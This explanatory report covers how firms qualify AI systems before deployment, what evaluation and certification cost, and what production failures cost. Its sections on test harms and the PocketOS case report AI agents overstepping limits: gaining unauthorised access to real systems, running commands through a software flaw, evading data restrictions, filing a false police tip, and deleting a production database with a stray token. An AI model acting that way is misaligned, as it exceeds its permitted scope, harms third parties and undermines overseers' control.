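# Qualifying AI systems before deployment and the cost of failures in production

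## What it means to qualify an AI system before deployment

Qualifying a system means gathering evidence before release and judging whether it shows that the system is fit for a stated use under stated conditions. Engineers have long qualified aircraft and military equipment. The same task now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that advise customers, search records or act through other software. Gathering the evidence costs money and delays the release. A firm that skips this work discovers the faults in production, that is, in real use, where the firm or its customers bear the losses.

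A hypothetical firm receives about 2,000 refund requests a week, or roughly 100,000 a year, and is considering an AI agent to settle them. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over several steps, unlike a simple chatbot, which only answers questions. This agent would read each request, look up the order, apply the refund policy, and pay or refuse. Each request it handles would save the firm $2, and each failure would cost $200, counting the lost money, the complaint and the repair work.

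### Verification, validation and certification

The vocabulary comes largely from standards bodies. *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a standard on AI testing, uses "evaluation" as the umbrella term for finding out whether, or how far, something meets documented criteria. Verification is evaluation against a specification, to establish whether the developers built what the client asked for. Validation is evaluation against the needs of the intended use. Testing is one method of evaluation. It is a strictly specified and repeatable measurement, such as scoring a system on a fixed set of inputs.

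Suppose the firm's specification covers refunds for whole orders, and the agent handles those correctly, so it passes verification. If a third of real customers want money back for one item out of five, and the specification omits this, the agent fails validation. Only someone who knows how the agent will be used can discover the gap, which is why NIST makes knowledge of the use case and its context a precondition of validation. Qualification draws on both verification and validation, but validation ultimately determines whether a system is fit for a stated use. The field has not settled on how to use these terms. In August 2026, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for designing test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) assessments, and invited comment on the definitions of these terms.

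Certification is a formal statement by an authorised or independent body that a system, or the process that made it, meets set requirements. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a page by a former association of accreditation bodies, quotes the international standard's definition, "third-party attestation", and notes that people mostly associate certification with management system standards such as ISO 9001. That kind of certificate covers how an organisation runs its work, not whether a particular product performs. A statement of conformity also provides no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, according to a note in the standard that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reprints. A firm that buys a certified system may therefore still have to qualify it for handling its own refunds.

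### From aircraft and weapons to AI

Civil aviation supplied one of the early models. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, after the aviation industry had pushed for it. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), industry leaders believed that the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action. The FAA says the government issued its first airworthiness type certificate on 29 March 1927, to the Buhl Airster CA-3, a three-seat open biplane. A type certificate approves a design, and the manufacturer then builds copies of it.

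Defence procurement developed a more statistical practice, the production qualification test, in which the buyer takes random samples from the first production lot to check that the factory can make equipment that works. The buyer repeats the test if the design or the process changes significantly. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), places this test within a longer sequence. Developmental testing checks whether the equipment meets its technical specifications. Representative personnel then use it under realistic conditions in operational testing. Equipment goes into service if it passes and returns to the previous stage if it fails.

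Neither tradition transfers to AI intact. Conventional aviation assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) acknowledges that such explanations do not readily extend to a system that learned its task from data. The agency's approach is to keep the existing aviation rules and replace them only where they prove inadequate. The National Academies say more bluntly that the military sequence fails when applied to AI. They argue that deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data, so testing, fielding and retraining have to form a cycle. The test before release should therefore not be the last, though this argument gives no reason to omit it.

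Qualifying an AI system also differs from qualifying a factory product because copies of a program are identical, so there is no production lot to sample. Variation comes from the requests and often from the system itself, which may respond differently to the same input. Since nobody can yet predict a large model's behaviour from its design, qualification relies mostly on observing it, and the results are probabilities. NIST likewise expects AI evaluations to reveal tendencies more often than definite measures.

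### What a claim of reliability has to contain

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts the international definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". Saying only that an agent is 99% reliable leaves out the interval, the conditions and what counts as failure. Under the "reliability triangle" in Pan, Hong and Xie's *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a reliability claim is valid only if it includes a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence.

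A system's measured failure rate depends on how failure is defined. Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover wrong outcomes and also unacceptable processes, such as policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. For example, the refund agent might settle 1,000 test requests, pay the wrong sum in four, and in six others pay the right sum but include another customer's address in the confirmation. Its failure rate is 0.4% if only wrong payments count and 1% if privacy breaches count too. The definition also has to cover cautious behaviour. Pan and colleagues consider an agent reliable when it detects a gap in its information and passes the case to a human. They also classify a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning. That rule is hard to apply because, as they concede, the reasoning a model writes out may be a justification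 after the fact.

The operating envelope consists of the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim is supposed to hold. For the refund agent, it might be written requests in English from retail customers, under the current refund policy, with the payment and order systems working normally. It should also include how much hostile input to expect, because some customers will try to talk the agent into paying. The qualification doesn't apply outside the envelope, so a good result on English requests is no evidence about Spanish ones.

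The evidence for qualifying a system comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. An average score on a public benchmark is a poor substitute because it measures what a system can do, while reliability depends on how often the system does it correctly and without unacceptable side effects when the same demand recurs. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend, among other measures, the share of tasks on which a system succeeds in every one of several attempts.

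### The whole system is the thing to qualify

An AI model, such as a large language model, is only one part of what a firm deploys. The deployed system also includes the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into a working agent), the data the system retrieves, its permissions, and the people who supervise it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) shows how failures change with the setting. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, the same weakness may produce an invented refund policy, and an agent with access to payments can process the wrong refund or claim to have done something it never did. A model that ranks high on a public leaderboard can still fail in these ways.

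Faults can also arise from how the parts of a system interact. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant whose search component retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong, although no component appears to have failed when examined alone. Testing each part separately might well miss this. The people who use the software are also part of the system. If the refund firm plans to have a clerk approve large payments, a trial with no clerk, or with an unusually attentive one, tests a different system from the one the firm will deploy.

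A developer's test results can save a firm some work, but they cannot replace a trial of the agent with the firm's own policy, tools and customers. The developer understands how the model was made but, as NIST points out, is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while end users lack the developer's technical insight. The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to access the system as users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, but to keep the trial isolated from live services. In Australia's government standard, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate* applies the formal testing that decides a release to a numbered version of the system, as in ordinary software, so that everyone knows which version passed.

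### Failure rate, exposure and severity

Three quantities connect a test result with its consequences. The failure rate is the probability that one task, request or mile ends in a failure as defined for that system. Exposure is the number of tasks, requests or miles in a period. Severity is the loss from one failure, in money or in harm. Then:

expected failures = failure rate × exposure

expected loss = failure rate × exposure × average severity

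At a failure rate of 0.5%, the refund agent would produce 500 failures in a year of 100,000 requests, and lose the firm $100,000.

Failure counts mislead when they don't account for exposure, meaning how much each system was used. Pan and colleagues analyse disengagements, in which a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, reported by companies testing in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, so Waymo looks almost four times worse on raw counts. Per 1,000 miles, however, Waymo had 0.083 and Zoox 0.593, about seven times as many. A disengagement is not a crash, and the measure misses dangerous driving in which nobody took over. For AI agents, the natural unit of exposure may be task-hours or tool calls, but public records of failures seldom include either.

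Average severity can also hide rare, catastrophic failures. Pan and colleagues express risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and warn that severity in agents is often heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A year with 500 refund failures at $200 each costs $100,000, the same as a year with 499 failures at $100 each and one at $50,100. A trial of a few hundred requests would almost certainly miss the $50,100 failure. The flat $200 in the example is therefore a simplification, and regulators in fields such as aviation grade failures by severity and ask for stronger evidence where the harm could be greater.

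### Four outcomes of a release decision

The refund agent saves $2 per request and loses $200 per failure, so one failure cancels the savings on 100 requests. On money alone, the agent is worth releasing if its true failure rate is below 1%. The firm has only a test estimate of that rate when it decides whether to release the agent. The table shows the results over a year for two possible true rates.

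| True failure rate | Firm releases the agent | Firm holds the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (500 failures) | Right release: gains $100,000 | False hold: forgoes $100,000 |
| 2% (2,000 failures) | False release: loses $200,000 | Right hold: avoids losing $200,000 |

A false release deploys a system that should have been held back, and a false hold stops one that should have been deployed. Military reliability testing has older names for the chances of these errors. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments for Engineering, Development Qualification, and Production* lists them as "consumer's risk", the chance that the buyer accepts bad equipment, and "producer's risk", the chance that good equipment fails the test. Which error costs more depends on the case. If the true rates were 0.1% and 1.2% instead of those in the table, the false hold would forgo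 $180,000 and the false release would lose $40,000.

A false release is also easier to notice than a false hold, because it generates complaints. A false hold may leave no trace, since the savings it forgoes never appear in any account. A release can be right even if the system sometimes fails. The agent in the first row fails 500 times a year and is still worth having.

The criteria for release need not be only financial. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests naming some failures that the developer must fix and retest before release, however well the system does otherwise. For other failures, it proposes comparing the system with an earlier version, a similar system or human performance. The refund firm might reject any agent that discloses card numbers in testing, and otherwise require only that it make errors less often than the current clerks. Changing the criteria changes which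 releases count as false, so the firm should set them before it sees the results.

### The stability assumption

All of this reasoning assumes that the system and its inputs will continue to resemble those tested. Pan and colleagues accordingly treat evidence as valid only while the conditions in the envelope remain "materially unchanged". Some systems break this assumption by design. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation, and the Digital Transformation Agency warns that an adapting system can change its behaviour with no formal update and under the same version number. But a fixed model gives only partial protection. If the refund agent passes its trial in March, and by November the supplier has replaced the model, the firm has rewritten its policy or customers have begun sending different requests, how much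 of the March result still applies depends on what changed.

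## What evaluation and certification cost

The refund firm would pay for the computing used in each test run of its March trial, for people to write test cases and grade the results, and for any outside assessor and the paperwork the assessor requires. It would also lose the agent's earnings for the weeks the trial takes. Researchers have published good figures for computing costs, but the figures for human work are mostly day rates and estimates based on salaries.

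### Computing

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest public record of evaluation costs. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts, or attempts by one agent at one task, cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. The average cost of an evaluation ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive. The team expected that running Claude Opus 4.1, then one of the most expensive models, on that benchmark would cost about $20,000, so it did not run it.

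Much of the range comes from model prices. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The scaffold also affects cost. In a $22,000 comparison by Exgentic, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), which is linked to the EvalEval Coalition, a group that promotes the sharing of test results. Higher spending didn't reliably produce better results. On a benchmark of website tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

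The accounting gives these costs for testing one agent once:

| Benchmark | Work tested | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service for an airline | $0.31–$180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing 50 software faults | $4–$1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5–$1,610 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
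| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

These figures mostly describe models from 2025, and token prices change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. But according to *EarlyEval*, a September 2026 paper on cheaper agent testing, one pass through a software benchmark can still cost a few hundred dollars, and a development cycle may need dozens of passes.

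The airline benchmark is the closest to the refund agent's job. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) calculated from HAL's records that the median cost per task on this benchmark was $0.44, and that costs ranged from $0.01 to $3.61. At those prices, a trial of 1,000 refund requests would cost about $440 in computing, or $3,610 with the most expensive configuration.

A reliability test needs several attempts at each request, which multiplies the cost. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of everything in HAL, Princeton University's leaderboard, would have cost about $320,000 instead of $40,000. According to the HAL site, the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

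### Writing the tests and grading the answers

Setting up a single existing benchmark could take a person-week before HAL, whose shared software reduced that to hours. The software saves the refund firm little time, because the firm has to write its own test cases and a correct answer for each.

The firm also has to check that its test is valid. According to Hugging Face, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in their original form. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for their runs when they found that one airline scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, and they had to discard those results.

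Grading is cheap when software can compare an answer with a known one, such as the correct refund, but open-ended work costs more to grade. PaperBench grades replications of 20 research papers against 8,316 criteria. Using o3-mini as the judge costs $66 per paper, or $1,320 for all 20. Using o1, a stronger model, costs about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all 20, about twice the $8,000 it costs to have an o1 agent attempt the papers.

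Automatic grading also makes mistakes. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, Princeton University lists one agent at 77.8% by the automatic grader and 95.5% after manual scoring. That error could have wrongly blocked the agent's deployment. A score can also lead to an agent being wrongly approved if it omits something important. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. To tell such cases apart, they had a language model search the agents' logs for bad behaviour, then checked by hand a sample of what it flagged.

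A rough estimate shows how the refund firm's costs break down. Suppose staff cost $40 an hour, writing a request with its correct answer takes ten minutes, and checking one log for wrong payments, privacy breaches and broken rules takes five.

| Item | 1,000 requests, run once | 1,000 requests, run eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the cases | $6,700 | $6,700 |
| Computing | $440 | $3,520 |
| Grading by hand | $3,300 | $26,700 |
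| Total | $10,400 | $36,900 |

On these assumptions, human work makes up at least 90% of the cost in both columns. The firm would therefore save far more by having software check the payments and staff read only a sample of logs than by testing a cheaper model.

### Why shortening an agent test saves less

Running fewer tasks also saves money, and the savings are very large for fixed sets of questions. HELM, a suite of language-model tests that Stanford University released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Hugging Face reports that Perlitz and colleagues later cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. This works because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help rank them, and the differences between models tend to lie in a small share of the questions. Another method, tinyBenchmarks,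 replaced the 14,000 questions of the MMLU exam with 100 and estimated the full score with an error of about 2%.

Ndzomga applied similar reasoning to agents. Under a standard model from educational testing, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and less than 0.05 at 95%. Ndzomga therefore kept only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. This removed 44–70% of the tasks, reducing their number by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face gives the saving as a factor of 2 to 3.5.

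The saving is so much smaller for several reasons. The agent benchmarks in the study had 45 to 307 tasks, while question sets often have thousands, so there was less to cut. Each remaining task is also a long run of many steps, which adds cost and randomness. An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, so tasks that distinguished between last year's agents may not do so for new ones. On one science benchmark, only four tasks fell within the chosen band, too few for the method to work.

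Even with these modest savings, the shortened tests preserve only the ranking of agents. Ndzomga found that they put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order when the scaffold was new, but predicted the actual scores much less accurately. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, fell from 0.90 in the easiest setting to 0.65 with new scaffolds and 0.54 when Ndzomga split the agents at random. On one benchmark it went below zero.

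A ranking may be enough for choosing between two suppliers, but the refund firm needs to know whether its agent's failure rate is below 1%, the break-even rate. Two agents with failure rates of 0.5% and 0.8% would rank in the same order as two with rates of 2% and 8%, yet the firm should release either of the first pair and neither of the second. Ndzomga's filter also discards the tasks that agents nearly always pass, which is where an agent good enough to release will have most of its failures. tinyBenchmarks does estimate a score, but its error of about 2% is twice the firm's break-even rate.

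*EarlyEval* saves money differently. Its classifiers predict from a partial run whether the agent will succeed, so the tester can stop early. On three benchmarks, this preserved each agent's success rate as well as the ranking, which is closer to what the refund firm needs. But if a refund agent's run is stopped early, the tester won't see any mistake the agent would have made with the payment, which is the last step.

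### What an independent assessor charges

BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) is a rare public price list for independent assessment of AI. BSI, a British standards and certification group, assesses products under EU law, and its list includes checks of AI systems against the EU's AI Act. As of October 2025, these were advertised prices rather than amounts customers had paid, because BSI was still seeking designation as an official assessor under the Act.

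Consider a company with one site that wants a certificate for one high-risk AI system. BSI sets the number of days for each customer, with a minimum of three for the technical documentation, data and model. If that work takes five days and the review of the company's quality management system (its documented procedures for controlling its work) takes another five, the first-year bill is:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
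|---|---|---|
| Application | Fixed fee | €6,535 |
| Quality management system | 5 days × €2,390 | €11,950 |
| Documentation, data and model | 5 days × €4,356 | €21,780 |
| Annual management | Lowest tier, full year | €2,720 |
| Total | | €42,985 |

BSI takes 15% off for a small company, which would bring the total to about €36,500. It does not refund the application fee if the company fails. Changing the certificate later costs at least €1,088 each time, plus the cost of any new assessment. These figures exclude the cost of the company's own work to prepare the documents and run the tests that the assessor will examine.

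### The disputed cost of the EU AI Act

Estimates of what that internal work costs have been disputed since before the Act became law. The early ones are now mainly of historical interest. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led the study behind the European Commission's original cost estimates and defended it in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of a draft rule for general-purpose models. More recent official figures are in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The estimates differ widely partly because they cover different things.

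| Source | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| CEPS, 2021 | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | A quality management system for one company that has none |
| The Future Society, 2023 | About €824,000 per model | Internal evaluation (€362,500), external evaluation (€101,162), paperwork and quality system (€360,000) |
| European Commission, 2025 | About €8,000 per system | Documentation and provision of information only |
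| European Commission, 2025 | €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million | Maximum compliance costs for all providers of high-risk systems, plus verification |

By CEPS's figures, a company starting from nothing would spend four to eight times as much on building its quality management system as on the BSI bill above. The main dispute in 2021 was whether to count that system at all. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, had put the cost to a small business at up to €400,000. CEPS replied that this number probably combined the highest set-up cost with a year's maintenance, and that only a company with no such system would pay it in full. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, defended including the system, while Commission staff called its inclusion misleading because most companies making AI already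 had one. Both could be right about different companies, since a start-up may face most of the cost and an established manufacturer of regulated products very little.

The Center's larger claim, that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025, is less well supported. CEPS believed that the Center had applied a 17% compliance overhead to all investment in AI. The underlying study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and it applied the 17% only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. CEPS was defending its own work, but its correction follows from the study's stated assumptions.

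The Future Society's figures are useful mainly because they put a price on expert labour. It costed internal evaluation as three months' work by three operations and legal staff at €200,000 a year and two specialist testers at almost €425,000 a year. It had no market price for external evaluation, which academics and non-profits then carried out, so it based its estimate on interviews and comparable industries. The estimated total was 1.34% of the investment in the smallest model it considered and 0.22% of the investment in GPT-4. Although the organisation was arguing for stricter rules, it used San Francisco salaries and other assumptions that would tend to raise the estimate.

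The Commission's 2025 document is newer, but its totals come from the original impact assessment, and the Commission acknowledges that there is no reliable evidence on compliance costs from which to calculate the effect of other simplifications. It does estimate that companies would pay 34% more, or €68–204 million a year, if the rules applied before technical standards were ready. That percentage comes from a survey in which 40% of respondents gave no figure. If we use 80% for the highest band of answers and the midpoints of the other two, the average is 34% only if we count the respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Averaging over only the companies that answered would give about 57%.

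Most of these costs are still forecasts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. It deferred the dates for high-risk systems, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the text.

### Delay

The tasks in an agent evaluation can take weeks to run one after another. Kapoor and colleagues reduced this to hours by spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines. Human review is harder to speed up this way. BSI offers a "dedicated" document review with a more predictable timetable for €10,925 a day instead of €4,356, which would add €32,845 to the cost of a five-day review. Delay also costs the refund firm money. If its agent's true failure rate is 0.5%, the firm forgoes about $1,900 for each week it waits.

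### When the test itself does harm

Testing an agent can also harm people who are not involved in the test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

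Investigating the incidents was a large task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious. The incidents also caused delays. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks while it improved containment and monitoring.

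Ordinary tests can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around data restrictions. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

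Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the developers had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted an invented sighting through the police tip form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

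*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reported that Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Disconnecting a test protects outsiders but makes the test less like real use, and evaluators cannot see offline how an agent that will browse the web in production treats live websites. Anthropic's guidance to its testing partners makes isolation the default but allows some tests with internet access if the evaluators can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

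The refund firm has an easier problem. It can build a copy of its order and payment systems, with invented customers and no real money, and let the agent make its mistakes there. The copy adds to the cost of the trial, and the firm has to keep it similar enough to the live systems that trial results are evidence of how the agent will perform in them.

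## What failures in production cost

The refund firm counts each failure of its agent as a loss of $200. That figure has to cover several kinds of loss. The wrong payment is the direct damage. The firm also bears the cost of repair and rollback, as staff find the fault, reverse what they can and perhaps return to the old process. Customers may claim compensation, and a court or regulator may add a penalty. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that courts have already sanctioned law firms for filings with AI-generated citations. The firm may lose trade while the service is down, or afterwards if customers leave. Third parties may suffer losses that never reach the firm's accounts, which weakens its incentive to test. The firm also pays clerks to check the agent's work, even when nothing goes wrong.

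Lost trade can be the largest cost of a failure, but it is easy to leave out of an estimate. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that business interruption is commonly the biggest part of a cyber insurance claim. The size of this loss depends on whether people can still do the work without the system. Hinton describes a large retailer that used AI for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work. When an outage that AI had not caused took down the platform the AI ran on, the distribution centres switched to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. Michael Daum, who heads the AI claims centre at the insurer Allianz Commercial, attributes more of the loss to the retailer's dependence on AI than to the outage itself. The refund firm would be in the same position if it dismissed its clerks and then had to switch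 off the agent. It could measure this risk before release by settling a day's requests by hand.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, about 30 hours later.

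The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it allowed any operation on the account. The agent sent one delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the volume's backups, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

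The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, and expected the billing mismatches to take weeks to clear up. Crane's account does not include a figure for the financial loss.

The damage was smaller than it first looked. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company later recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware describes the data as restored "apparently in full". But in August, Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, still left out the recovery. Anyone estimating severity from that account would count a days-long disruption as a permanent loss of three months' records.

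Crane says that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, two simple tests that don't involve AI could have prevented the failure. Trying the token on a disposable volume would have shown in minutes that it could delete storage, and a practice recovery would have shown that the backups disappeared along with the volume.

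A trial of the agent itself might have missed the fault, because the agent could have completed hundreds of ordinary tasks without breaking its written instructions against running destructive commands. A more revealing trial would have recreated the obstacle, with a faulty credential and a stray token in an isolated copy of the system, to see whether the agent stopped and asked for help. Railway now delays every deletion through its programming interface by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions on its dashboard. This delay applies whatever the agent does, so it leaves the failure rate unchanged but makes each failure much less severe.

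### Deloitte's references and Air Canada's fares

In December 2024, Deloitte Australia signed a contract worth about A$440,000 with Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties. Deloitte's report cited a court ruling and academic papers that do not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a judge, according to torre.news' *Deloitte caught filing $290k government report with AI errors*. The corrected version fixed more than a dozen errors and disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, CFO Dive reports, or about 22% of the contract.

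The refund is a poor measure of the total loss because it leaves out Deloitte's work on the corrections, the department's time and any damage to the firm's reputation. The department's loss also depends on whether the review is still reliable. In RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a department spokesman says the substance of the review stands and its recommendations are unchanged, while a critic says nobody can trust recommendations built on a flawed method that Deloitte had not originally disclosed. If the critic is right, the loss is closer to the whole A$440,000, plus the cost of any bad decision based on the review.

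Looking up each reference before delivery would have exposed the invented sources. Checking 200 references at five minutes each would take about 17 hours. Instead, a welfare academic found the errors, and DEWR asked Deloitte for an urgent explanation after a journalist passed on the academic's concerns. Looking up a reference is less useful when the paper is real but doesn't support the claim, because somebody has to read the paper to notice.

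*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early legal case about a customer-service chatbot. Pan and colleagues recount that the airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which are special fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. This fault is among the easier ones to test for because an airline has written fare rules. Testers can turn each rule into questions, phrase them as a grieving customer might, and compare the answers with the rule. A few dozen questions would probably expose a mistake that the chatbot made in most such conversations but miss one that it made once in a thousand. The case concerns one wrong answer, so we can't tell from it how many other people asked the same question or how many of them got the right answer.

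### Counts without exposure

That gap affects nearly all public evidence on AI failures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's yearly count of AI incidents rose from 179 in 2023 to 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to an Allianz Commercial press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026). The count grew by more than 150% in two years, but the failure rate could have risen or fallen. Incidents per use would have risen by about 27% if AI use doubled over the period, and fallen by about 37% if it quadrupled. More thorough reporting would also raise the count, even if the systems behaved the same.

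Pan and colleagues therefore use such incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They propose that registries publish exposure figures, such as the number of systems deployed, with each failure report. Until then, the refund firm can use public incidents to decide what to test for, but it has to measure its failure rate in its own trial.

### A few failures dominate the losses

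Severity is also hard to estimate, because losses are often heavy-tailed. Hinton reports Allianz's view that a case such as a truck crash involving a driver-assistance system could cost the insurance industry about $100 million, though the press release is less clear about whether that figure covers one case or several. A $100 million loss would equal 500,000 of the refund firm's $200 failures. Allianz also says that an AI-enhanced ransomware attack can cost 1,000 times as much if it reaches data theft and encryption as it would if the victim detected and contained it early. These are an insurer's examples of large losses, and they don't establish how often losses of each size occur.

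An average taken from a short record can be badly wrong when losses follow this pattern. Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 refund failures cost $100, and the remaining one costs $1 million, perhaps because the agent repeats a wrong payment all weekend. The true average is about $200. At 500 failures a year, the chance of a $1 million failure in any one year is about 5%. In the other years, the firm would record an average of $100. If it used that figure, it would put the break-even failure rate at 2% instead of 1%, and might release an agent that fails 1.5% of the time and loses money in the long run. In a year with a $1 million failure, the average would be about $2,100, and the firm might stop using an agent worth keeping.

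Pooling data from many firms normally makes the average loss more stable, but it helps less when the firms share a supplier. If hundreds of companies run refund agents on one model and an update makes it misread dates, they all fail in the same week. Salangsang cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who says the industry can absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims that trace back to one AI provider's error. Some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once.

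### What insurance records show

Insurers see more losses than anyone else, but they don't yet have a clear count of those caused by AI. AI rose from tenth place in 2025 to second in 2026 in Allianz's annual ranking of business concerns, but it would not be among the top 20 causes of loss in the insurer's claims data. Allianz attributes much of this difference to classification. Staff use AI tools without documenting it, and insurers record the resulting losses as cyber, product liability, crime, or directors' and officers' claims. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it.

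Losses beyond the confirmed ones surely exist, but Allianz gives no estimate of their total. Daum calls the confirmed losses "just the tip of the iceberg", but this is a forecast from a company that sells insurance against such losses. The claims data would look much the same if AI had so far caused few large losses.

Only some of what insurers call AI losses are production failures in any case. Allianz sorts them into four types:

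| Type of loss | Example | Could a test before release help? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A driver-assistance system misses a vehicle in the blind spot | Yes |
| Related | Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about a company's AI | Rarely, since the fault lies in what executives said |
| Accelerated | Criminals use a deepfake video call to obtain a payment | No, since the criminals' AI worked as they intended |
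| Dependency | Warehouses stall when the platform behind their AI goes down | Partly, if the firm rehearses working without it |

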